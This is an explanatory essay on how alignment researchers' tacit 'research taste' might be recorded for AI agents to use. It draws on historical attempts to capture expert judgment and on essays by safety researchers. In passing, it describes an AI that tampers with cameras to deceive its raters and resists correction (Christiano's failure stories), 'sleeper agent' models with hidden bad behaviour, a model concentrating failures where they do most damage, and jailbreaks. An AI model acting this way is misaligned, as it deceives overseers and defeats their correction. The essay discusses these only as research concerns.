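# Capturing alignment researchers' tacit judgment in forms AI agents can use

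## Research judgment and the forms in which it could be recorded

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of how to find out when they don't. Researchers run experiments in which they train models under different conditions and measure how they behave, or examine the numbers inside a network for signs of what it is computing. They also work on questions closer to philosophy, such as what it would mean for a system to have a goal at all. The field is young and small, and its experienced researchers have a good deal of judgment that they have never written down. As AI agents (models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) take on more of the research, several groups have tried to put some of that judgment into a form that agents could use.

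### Tacit knowledge and research taste

Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of why such judgment goes unwritten. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge a person uses reliably but cannot fully state as rules, such as how to pick a friend's face out of a crowd or merge into traffic.

Some of a senior researcher's judgment is unwritten only because nobody has asked about it. She might know that a certain dataset is full of errors, for example, and an interview would be enough to record that. Her tacit judgment is harder to record. She might feel that a proposal will go nowhere before she can say why, and the reasons she then finds may not be the ones that led her to that view.

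Researchers call much of this judgment "taste". *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Individual researchers such as Neel Nanda have written much longer accounts. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), a study of whether AI agents have taste, defines it as judging, before anyone knows the outcome, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The timing matters for testing taste because nearly everybody can identify the good experiment once the results are in.

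Three judgments are at issue: which problems matter, when a direction is a dead end, and whether a result is strong enough to believe and build on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from the AI company about automating its own work, says people still make all three better than the company's models. The judgments differ in how soon a researcher learns that she was wrong. If she trusts a bad result, a failed replication may correct her within months, but if she wrongly declares a direction dead, people stop working on it and the mistake may never be discovered. Mistakes about which problems matter are even harder to discover in alignment, because many of the problems concern systems that nobody has built.

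### Why anyone would record it in advance

Research taste doesn't ordinarily need to be written down, because junior researchers pick it up by working near a senior one for a few years and bringing her their half-finished results. This depends on each senior researcher having only a few juniors, and AI agents would far outnumber the senior researchers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI labour could greatly speed up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce. He expects those people to run out of time unless developers hold capabilities back considerably. His remedy is to automate alignment research as well, up to the level of top human experts. He lists a shortage of data among the ways this could fail, since the field has few examples of good work and few experts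 who can give feedback.

Human direction and review limit how much agents can speed up a project. The limit follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If direction and review take up a fraction *s* of a project's time, and agents do everything else *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). When *s* is 5%, agents that work a hundred times faster than people give a speed-up of about 17, and infinitely fast agents give only 20. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck of this kind, and that its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. Recording researchers' judgment for agents to use is an attempt to reduce *s* without losing that judgment. If it is recorded in advance, people can test the record while they still have time to check the agents' choices by hand.

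Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed a set of public metrics in September. A Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the share Claude led in February at under 1% and describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate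 Claude assigned the level of automation.

So a Claude model graded Claude's share. The estimate also covers all of AI development, and safety is a small part of that. KSL reports that safety research used about 6% of research computing power in a sample week in July, though it counted work useful for both safety and capability as capability.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the same acceleration. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

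Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR looked at agents inside four frontier labs and found no evidence that any lab relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Models may acquire research taste as they improve, which would make recording it unnecessary. Anthropic raises this possibility and has run a relevant test. Its staff found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%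 of the time. Many of the sessions were also closer to debugging, such as working out why a training run keeps crashing, than to deciding how to spend a year.

Kanke's experiment comes closer to that decision. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five, and ranked each set before any of the experiments ran. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models, two of them from the original six, audited the results without being told which model had proposed each experiment. The proposers' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that these first choices beat the simpler rule of taking whichever experiment the agent wrote down first.

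### Outcome-gradable and fuzzy tasks

Agents need recorded judgment least where a number can stand in for it. An outcome-gradable task is a research task whose success a program can score automatically, for example on a held-out test set, meaning data that the researchers kept back from training. Anthropic describes an alignment example from April 2026. It gave a team of automated alignment researchers (agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments largely on their own) the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and the score was the share of the gap recovered:

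(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers three quarters of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They could try something, check the score and try again without asking anyone. But people had chosen the problem and built the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, a weakness that further improving the score would not have revealed.

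A fuzzy task has no agreed automatic score, so somebody has to judge the quality of the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how well models judge safety research proposals, gives the example of detecting when a model is being deceptive. To score a detector, one must know which statements were deceptive, and it is hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to a model accurately. The study also mentions forecasting the risks of future AI systems, where the answer comes too late to be useful for grading.

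Carlsmith draws a finer distinction, dividing the work into three groups. The first is "number-go-up" tasks. The second is ordinary empirical science, where experiments constrain the argument but people still have to interpret the results. The third is conceptual work, where the main check is people thinking about it. He believes a lot of alignment research belongs to the middle group and is fairly hopeful about automating it. He is less hopeful about conceptual work, and the difficulty of checking it also gives critics a reason to distrust the automation of fuzzy work generally.

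### One verdict in four forms

The proposal, researcher and verdicts in this example are invented. An agent proposes building a lie detector for a language model. It will ask the model 2,000 factual questions, telling it to answer half truthfully and half falsely, and record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. The agent will then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads those numbers, to tell the two halves apart. It will consider the project a success if the probe reaches 95% accuracy on held-out questions.

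A senior researcher dislikes this within a minute. She thinks lie detection matters a great deal, but the probe could reach 95% by detecting the instruction to lie without detecting the lie itself.

She could add a line to a direction document, a text telling researchers or agents which problems to work on, which to avoid, and why:

> Build detectors for lies the model was not told to tell. Avoid projects that train and test only on instructed lies, because a probe can succeed there by detecting the instruction.

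Writing this line takes her five minutes, and it applies directly to proposals that nobody has thought of yet. The line records the rule and one reason for it, but not its exceptions or how much weight she gives it. For example, she probably wouldn't object if instructed lies served only as a quick first check, but an agent with only the line can't tell. She also has to work out the rule before she can write it, so the line mostly leaves out whatever is tacit in her judgment.

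A worked critique goes through the one proposal in front of her:

> The probe's accuracy will look excellent, but I'd learn nothing from it, since every false answer comes with an instruction to answer falsely. Try the probe on 50 cases where the model lies to win a game and nobody has mentioned lying. If it does no better than chance there, stop. If it does better, show me the false alarms before the accuracy.

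A critique preserves the researcher's reasoning: the rival explanation, a quick test that would separate it from the hoped-for one, and the point at which to give up. It doesn't show how widely the lesson applies, so an agent planning a study of a quite different behaviour has to work out for itself that the lesson concerns confounded data and not games. A good critique might also take the researcher an hour to write, and she may have found its reasons after reaching her verdict.

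For an annotated example she scores the proposal against a rubric (written criteria and a scale) and leaves notes beside the passages that bothered her:

| Criterion | Score, 1 to 5 | Her note |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the problem | 5 | "We need this." |
| Approach | 2 | Beside the instruction to lie: "The probe can cheat off this." |
| Evidence | 1 | Beside the 95% target: "Wouldn't change my mind." |
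| Overall | 2 | "Right problem, wrong test." |

The scores keep her three judgments separate, so a low overall mark doesn't hide her enthusiasm for the problem. A second researcher can also score the same proposal to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same items. An agent's operators can paste the whole record into its prompt as an in-context example, a worked case that guides a model without changing it. But a rubric has no place for a consideration its designer left out, and two researchers may give different scores for the same judgment. Baig and colleagues used a similar form, on which researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 overall, on its high-level idea and on its approach, wrote comments, and reported their confidence.

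A preference label needs a second proposal. Let proposal B, also invented, use the same probe but test it on 150 transcripts in which the model lied, unprompted, to win a negotiation game. The record is then a single entry:

> B over A.

A researcher who labels proposal B as better than proposal A need not give a reason, so the label can carry judgment that she is unable to put into words. Labeling takes seconds once she has read both proposals, and with enough labels engineers can train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to give scores that are used to train another model. But a choice between two items holds at most one bit of information. B has the better test but also the smaller dataset, so this one label could reflect a preference for either. Telling these apart would take many labels, over pairs in which test quality and dataset size vary separately. The label also doesn't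 show whether either project is worth running.

Most conversions between the forms can't be reversed. Baig and colleagues derived their preference pairs from the overall scores, but nobody could rebuild the scores, let alone the comments, from the pairs.

### Whether the judgment was captured, and whether the model used it

A record of this kind may fail to capture the researcher's judgment. The natural check is to withhold some of her verdicts from the record, have someone else judge the same proposals using only the record, and compare the two sets of verdicts. Perfect agreement is too much to expect, since she might not repeat all her own verdicts a month later. Agreement with her also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Carlsmith points out that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a faithful copy of one senior researcher's judgment may be a poor guide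 to what another would say.

Models may also fail to act on a sound record. An agent can repeat the line about instructed lies, agree with it, and then propose another probe trained on instructed lies. One could test for this by running the same agents on the same problem with and without the record and comparing what they choose to do. Comparing only how well they do is weaker evidence. Agents might score higher because the direction document mentioned a useful dataset, not because they used the researcher's judgment. Agents that faithfully followed a researcher's mistaken fondness for small datasets would be using their record, even if they scored poorly.

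## Earlier attempts to write down expert judgment

By the 1970s, sociologists, programmers and psychologists were all working on the problem of putting expert judgment into writing, mostly without reference to each other. Their results are relevant to which kinds of record are likely to work.

### Copying a laser from written instructions

The TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and physicists elsewhere tried to copy it. The laser suited a study of how knowledge spreads because a copy either worked or didn't. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at the seven British laboratories he could find that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five in North America.

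Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Scientists twice tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and they failed both times.

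Some of the missing knowledge was easy to state once somebody had noticed it. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor. A physicist working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode is then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stops the laser working. A physicist who had visited another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up beside the electrode.

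Laboratories with working lasers could also be wrong about what mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to do this found it impossible. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So an expert's account can include unnecessary requirements as well as leave out necessary ones.

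Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures, because the laboratories were also competing. Some physicists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article never gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. Collins also did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published sources. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American group was trying to follow it when Collins wrote, though it had first telephoned the article's authors to check the tolerances.

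Collins (2001) later sorted experimenters' tacit knowledge into five kinds. The first is knowledge that scientists conceal. The second goes unsaid because the person explaining and the person learning are attending to different details. The third has to be shown. The fourth is knowledge that nobody has recognised as important, like the position of the capacitor. The fifth consists of abilities that people use without knowing how, such as forming a grammatical sentence. Much of this knowledge can be made explicit once somebody is willing to share it or notices that it matters, but the fifth kind is much harder to write down.

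In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins added a collective kind of tacit knowledge. Taber (2013), in a review of the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and that individuals draw on it. An alignment researcher's sense of what counts as convincing evidence may be partly of this kind, since it depends on what her colleagues currently accept. If so, a document recording it would go out of date as those standards changed.

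### Interviewing specialists for rules

An expert system is a program that reasons from specialists' knowledge, often stored as if-then rules. Knowledge engineers, who build these systems, usually get the rules by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a well-known example from Stanford University, recommended drugs for serious infections.

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, shows a user adding a rule to the program's 1974 version. The user types four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium with a particular reaction to a laboratory stain), it is anaerobic, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. The conclusion is that the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*. When prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user enters 9. The program then prints the rule, with the stain and the shape as separate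 conditions, for the user to approve.

After adding the rule, the engineer reran old cases to see whether the change had broken anything and took any problems back to the specialist. The specialist then tried new cases until the program failed on one, and the two repeated the process.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five Stanford faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read the same case summaries that the program used, and each prescribed treatment. MYCIN's advice and the treatment each patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged them all without knowing who had written each one, or that one set came from a computer.

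| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 | 4.4 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 |

MYCIN received more ratings of "acceptable" than anyone else, but only two more than the best faculty member, and ten cases are too few to tell which was better. The evaluators also disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

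Yu and colleagues' evaluation is good evidence that MYCIN's advice was about as acceptable as a specialist's. It is weaker evidence that the program had captured anyone's judgment, because they didn't compare its advice with what the specialists behind its rules would have prescribed. There was little doubt that MYCIN would follow its rules, since its code applied them mechanically, but no comparable mechanism forces an AI agent to follow a direction document in its prompt.

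Knowledge engineers called building the rule base the bottleneck because it was so slow. *Knowledge Engineering* gives several reasons. The engineer knew far less about the subject than the specialist did, and the vocabulary a specialist uses with a novice is probably too crude for solving hard problems. Some specialists could decide how certain a new rule should be only by comparing it with similar ones, although the builders had expected them to write each rule without looking at the others. These specialists also sometimes had to understand how the program would use the rule. The builders concluded that they had underestimated the intellectual effort required.

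The builders couldn't easily tell from testing which rules were worth keeping. Some rules never took effect in any test case. Some of these contained mistakes, but others covered very unusual circumstances, and the builders thought much of the expertise lay in rules like that.

In *Major Lessons from This Work*, another chapter from the project, the builders say that they lost some expressive power by representing all knowledge in rules and tables. Some fields also have nobody to interview, as the textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* points out. Alignment research has a similar problem when it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet.

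### Fitting a model to an expert's verdicts

Some psychologists collected experts' decisions without interviewing the experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modelled each psychologist as a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg used the patients' real diagnoses only afterwards, to test whether the psychologist or the model had been more accurate.

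The model was more accurate than the psychologist for 25 of the 29. The average gain was small. The models' scores correlated .31 with the real diagnoses, compared with .28 for the psychologists. The models also did better on patients who weren't used to build them. When Goldberg fitted the models on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 79% of comparisons.

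A copy of an expert's judgment can be more accurate than the original. For example, a clinician might rate how ill her patients are by adding two test scores, but tiredness and distraction push each rating a point too high or too low. A formula that adds the same two scores would avoid those errors.

| Patient | Test A | Test B | Her rule, A + B | Her actual rating | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
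| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Her ratings average 3 when test A is 1, and 5 when it is 3. A two-point rise in test A goes with a two-point rise in her rating, which gives test A a weight of 1. The same calculation gives test B a weight of 1, so the fitted model is A + B, which is her own rule without the errors from her bad days. She gave the first three patients the same rating, while the model rates the first differently from the other two. The errors cancel exactly here because the example is contrived. Real errors cancel only roughly, and over many cases. Mistakes in her rule don't cancel, so if test B is worthless, the model still gives it weight.

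Goldberg also used an equation that shows what fitting throws away. In simplified form:

psychologist's accuracy = (model's accuracy × consistency) + valid judgment the model missed

Accuracy is the correlation with the real diagnoses, and consistency is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the model's. With Goldberg's averages, the first part is the model's accuracy times the psychologist's consistency, .31 × .77, or about .24. The second part is about .05, so the total is close to the .28 he observed (averages over 29 people don't add up exactly). This second part covers anything a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination. The models did better because they removed more noise than insight, but the insight they removed may have been what the psychologists would have found hardest to explain.

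*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cast doubt on the idea that the models worked by preserving the expert's rule. In all five studies Dawes reviewed, including Goldberg's, the fitted models were more accurate on average than the people. But he and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had also tried random weights, keeping only each weight's direction, so that a higher test score still counted in a student's favour. The random weights did about as well as the fitted ones overall, and equal weights did better than the fitted ones in every study.

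So the exact weights mattered little. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features, and then rated the overall severity. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the recorded features did predict survival. If research judgment works similarly, a list of what a senior researcher checks in a proposal could be more useful than her overall score for it.

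Averaging several experts' ratings is another way to reduce noise. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model's .31, and a model fitted to that mean did no better. But averaging requires every expert to judge every case.

An accurate formula could still be abandoned. Goldberg had earlier developed one for the same diagnosis and checked it against real diagnoses, and Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. Yet Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using it because it made obvious errors.

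### Stated rules against fitted verdicts

MYCIN's builders recorded what specialists said about their decisions, and Goldberg recorded the decisions themselves. A few studies compared the two methods directly. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes a program with two sets of rules for diagnosing 17 diseases. Plant pathologists supplied one set by explaining how they made a diagnosis. A learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases the pathologists had diagnosed. On 340 cases, the program's first choice was correct 71.8% of the time with the stated rules and 97.6% with the derived ones. The stated rules still included the right disease among their possibilities in 96.9% of cases, so their errors were mainly in ranking.

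Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, objected that the learning program had started with some knowledge from experts, which confounded the comparison. In their experiment, business students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers, using four attributes such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then wrote rules to explain their grades. Ben-David and Mandel fitted models to 70% of each student's grades and used the remaining 30% to test both the models and the written rules. This comes very close to a direct test of how well each method captured a student's judgment, because both were tested against the student's own grades.

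The written rules predicted the grades poorly. On a five-point scale, their mean squared error was 1.27, compared with 0.53 for simple regression and 0.32 for a neural network, and the network was more accurate than the written rules for all 14 students. Judging by the spread of the grades, guessing the average grade every time would have given an error of about 1, so on average the rules were less accurate than that guess. Most students graded the lecturers in under 20 minutes but then needed more than an hour to write their rules.

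Ben-David and Mandel warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The students weren't experts, and only 14 of the 39 who graded lecturers completed the rules to their own satisfaction. They also didn't revise their rules, whereas MYCIN's specialists had revised theirs repeatedly by testing them on cases. So the experiment is fair evidence against a direction document that a researcher writes once and never tests, but much weaker evidence against one that she corrects whenever it leads to a bad choice.

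Like preference labels, a model fitted to an expert's verdicts leaves out the expert's reasons. It also needs cases that can all be described in the same terms. Goldberg's patients all had scores on the same 11 scales, but research proposals have no standard set of measurements. Somebody could score them on a rubric, but the scoring would require much of the judgment that the model is supposed to capture. A reward model, the modern version of this approach, avoids the scoring step by working directly from the text.

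Collecting enough verdicts is another obstacle. Dawes advises having 15 or 20 cases per variable before using regression weights instead of equal ones. With 11 variables, a busy researcher would have to read at least 165 proposals. Alignment researchers' verdicts on proposals are also noisy.

Goldberg's check against real diagnoses is the hardest part to reproduce. When a psychologist and the model disagreed, he could look up which was right. Fuzzy tasks have no answer to look up, so a disagreement might mean that the researcher was tired or that she noticed something the model leaves out. Showing her the same proposal again a few weeks later would help to distinguish the two. If her answer moves towards the model's, her first answer was probably noise. If she repeats her first answer, the model may lack part of her judgment, although she would repeat a settled prejudice just as reliably.

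## What alignment researchers have written about choosing research

Some senior alignment researchers have written down how they choose and run projects, mostly for junior colleagues. MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, includes essays by Paul Christiano, Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez in its course reading list. People have also begun giving such essays to agents. Nanda published *How I Think About My Research Process* in 2025, and a reader commented that they had condensed posts like it into standing instructions for a coding agent. The agent could then run a variation on a published experiment, which it had failed to do with simpler instructions. But the reader had revised the instructions using that same task, hadn't tested them systematically, and said they didn't yet cover starting a new project.

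### How a researcher acquires taste

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the computations inside models. He uses "taste" more broadly than Kanke does, for any open-ended decision during a project, such as whether an odd result deserves a follow-up. He divides it into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a waste of time. A conceptual framework is the technical knowledge that lets a researcher explain that feeling or overrule it. A strategic picture covers what the field needs and what people have already tried. Conviction keeps the researcher going through setbacks, though Nanda warns that people usually acquire it well before their intuitions are good.

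Much of the framework and the strategic picture could go into a document. Intuition is harder to write down, and Nanda mostly describes how his own feels. He gets excited when he sees unexpected structure and uneasy when a hypothesis might have other explanations. An agent can't do much with his unease, but it could copy his response, which is to look for the flaw behind the feeling and design an experiment to test it.

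He compares intuition to a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs many varied examples to improve. Researchers get few examples because their feedback is slow. An experiment may give results within hours or days, but finding out whether a project was a good idea can take months. A researcher who finishes two experiments a week and two projects a year would, after five years, have seen the results of about 500 experiments but only ten projects. Her sense of which experiment to run may therefore deserve much more trust than her sense of which problem to work on, and a document that recorded both with equal confidence would hide this difference.

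Nanda recommends finding more examples and learning more from each one. He compares a mentor's answers to labelled training data, and advises junior researchers to predict each answer before asking and, when they are wrong, to find out why. Published papers also provide examples, but the sample is biased because failures rarely appear in them.

Writing down some of this judgment can be quick. To write *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of his old blog posts and a long voice memo, and credited it as his co-author.

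### Proposing an algorithm and looking for how it fails

TIME describes Christiano as one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's rankings of its answers. In a 2021 essay on his research methodology, he set a goal of finding a way to train AI that would not produce a system that deceives people and resists correction, no matter how neural networks turn out to learn.

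He proposes a training algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces such a system or makes the AI uncompetitive. If he finds even one, he rejects the algorithm and proposes another.

In Christiano's first example, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it followed various plans. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos would rate highly. In his story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it finds a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows a convincing fiction. He didn't know whether this would happen in practice, but the story contradicted nothing he knew, so he moved on.

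His next proposal gave the raters AI assistants. He rejected it because the AI might know about events off camera that the assistants had no way to uncover. He then considered searching for models of the world that people could understand, and imagined an AI that simulated everything from atoms up. That story was impossible, since a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer, but a less extreme version was still plausible and still counted against the proposal.

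When Christiano can't find a plausible story of how an algorithm would fail, he makes the algorithm more concrete, which makes flaws easier to find. When every algorithm fails, he looks for a common reason, which might show that the worst-case problem has no solution. He would count that result as a success too. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

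An agent could run this loop almost as written, but it would have to decide which stories are plausible. One reader objected that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns, and that this worry could rule out any proposal. Christiano guards against this by adding detail to a story and checking whether it remains plausible, though he concedes that no story about the world can be fully precise.

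The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a goal that is easier to check, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs, and halving the error takes about four times as many inputs. ARC looks for ways to calculate the average from the network's weights that do at least as well. An agent could score its own attempts by measuring error and computing time, but the score wouldn't measure whether beating random sampling helps with alignment.

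### Which problems matter

In the 2024 interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using both a top-down approach, which starts from a problem, and a bottom-up one, which starts from something that seems to be working. His interest in testing whether models know they are being tested, for example, began when he asked a model a few questions and got interesting answers. He knew that other people cared about the topic, and he thought he could make progress on it, though he hadn't ranked it as the field's most important.

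A commenter called this a recipe for "very mediocre projects", because somebody else would probably have done similar work anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thought the underlying disagreement was about whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. An agent that quickly tries what others are discussing is valuable if promising agendas are not being pursued; otherwise, it will produce many papers that change little.

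In *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test because they can't tell which are most critical. It proposes sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and looking for gaps in it.

The institute's main example is debate, a training game in which honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer would have to show that training had taught the system to play well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system will behave similarly once in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. A project matters if it helps establish one of these claims. An agent could follow this reasoning itself, but the reasoning depends on debate being a promising approach. One commenter didn't expect debate to work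 but thought many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway.

For *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025), Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important. It calls the result a "tasting menu". Anthropic argues for the importance of each direction but doesn't rank them, and it lacked the capacity to pursue many of them. As of July 2026, its *Alignment Science Blog* had listed no replacement.

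UK AISI warns in *Our priority research areas* that it describes some areas in more detail only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, it says it deliberately chose areas that the field underrates. If an operator gave an agent the topics without these two notes, the agent might take the longest entry for the most important, or assume that anything missing was unimportant.

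### When to drop a direction

Perez thinks projects often get stuck making some progress without producing a result that clearly shows the idea works. He recommends comparing the project with the best alternative, because a researcher who asks only whether more work would be useful will nearly always answer yes. He once worked a fifth of his time on getting crowd workers to write tests for models, and each round took about a week. Then he had a language model write the tests over one weekend and got far more of them. The results were so much more promising that he dropped his main project, even though it had also been producing results.

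Nanda gives similar advice in *My Research Process* (2025), a companion post. He asks how he could find out fastest that a direction is doomed, then runs a rough experiment to test the assumption it depends on. Christiano gives up on an algorithm once he has one good story of how it could fail, but he keeps working on the problem.

These policies can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a training method does well in this week's experiments, but somebody describes a plausible way for it to fail in a much more capable model. Christiano would reject the method, while Perez would probably run more experiments. Christiano still favoured doing theory and experiments in parallel, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. Perez makes an exception for conceptual work. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which dangerous behaviours to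 build into test models. That partly led to their work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove.

The agendas give little guidance on when to abandon a research direction. UK AISI writes that debate faces a serious obstacle because a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. It is optimistic about finding a way around this but doesn't say when it would stop trying. Anthropic says almost nothing about when to give up on its directions.

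### What evidence should convince

Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. Early in a project, he thinks a close look at one example is fine. Later he wants numbers, and if case studies are necessary, he wants them picked at random so that the researcher can't favour the flattering ones. He still accepts a single example as evidence that something happens at least once.

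Some of Anthropic's entries contain judgments of this kind. On jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), the company argues that what matters is whether a model's answer would help somebody do harm, so counting how often it answers a forbidden question isn't enough. It also warns that probes trained on artificial examples of bad behaviour may fail on a model's own outputs, a concern close to the invented researcher's objection to training a lie detector on instructed lies.

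UK AISI thinks experiments on current models may be too weak to show that future ones are safe, so it wants mathematical proof as well. The proof would show that training meets a specification if it has enough data, computing power and so on, and experiments would check whether real training behaves as the proof assumes. Even this could leave a small error rate. A system that fails on one request in 10,000 will fail about 100 times in a million. Those failures might do little damage if they were scattered at random, but a capable model could concentrate them on the 100 requests where failure matters most. Perez's quick experiments are a good way to decide what to try next, but they couldn't meet UK AISI's standard for showing that a system is safe.

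### Sorting the advice for an agent

Some of the advice consists of rules that an agent could check, some consists of criteria that take judgment to apply, and some is to learn from experience.

| Source | A rule to check | A criterion needing judgment | A pointer to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Pick case studies at random | Could something simpler explain the result? | Ask a mentor what you are missing |
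| Christiano | If no failure story works, add detail to the algorithm | Is the failure story plausible? | Practise making vague stories precise |
| Perez | Look for a simpler experiment if the first one needs a month's preparation | Would the project matter if it succeeded? | Send a two-page plan to people you respect |
| UK AISI | Test whether a person with AI help matches a greater expert | Is being right most of the time safe enough? | Bring in researchers from the relevant field |

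The rules are mostly about how to run experiments, not how to choose them. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) gives the most detailed set and explicitly leaves out project selection. He weights getting ideas to work quickly at 70% of what makes a strong collaborator, and driving the project's direction at 20%. He tells researchers to try an idea in a chat window first, then add worked examples to the prompt, and to leave reinforcement learning until last. He also says that a model trained to choose between two answers should reach a test loss (a measure of error) below −log(0.5), or about 0.69, which is the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance.

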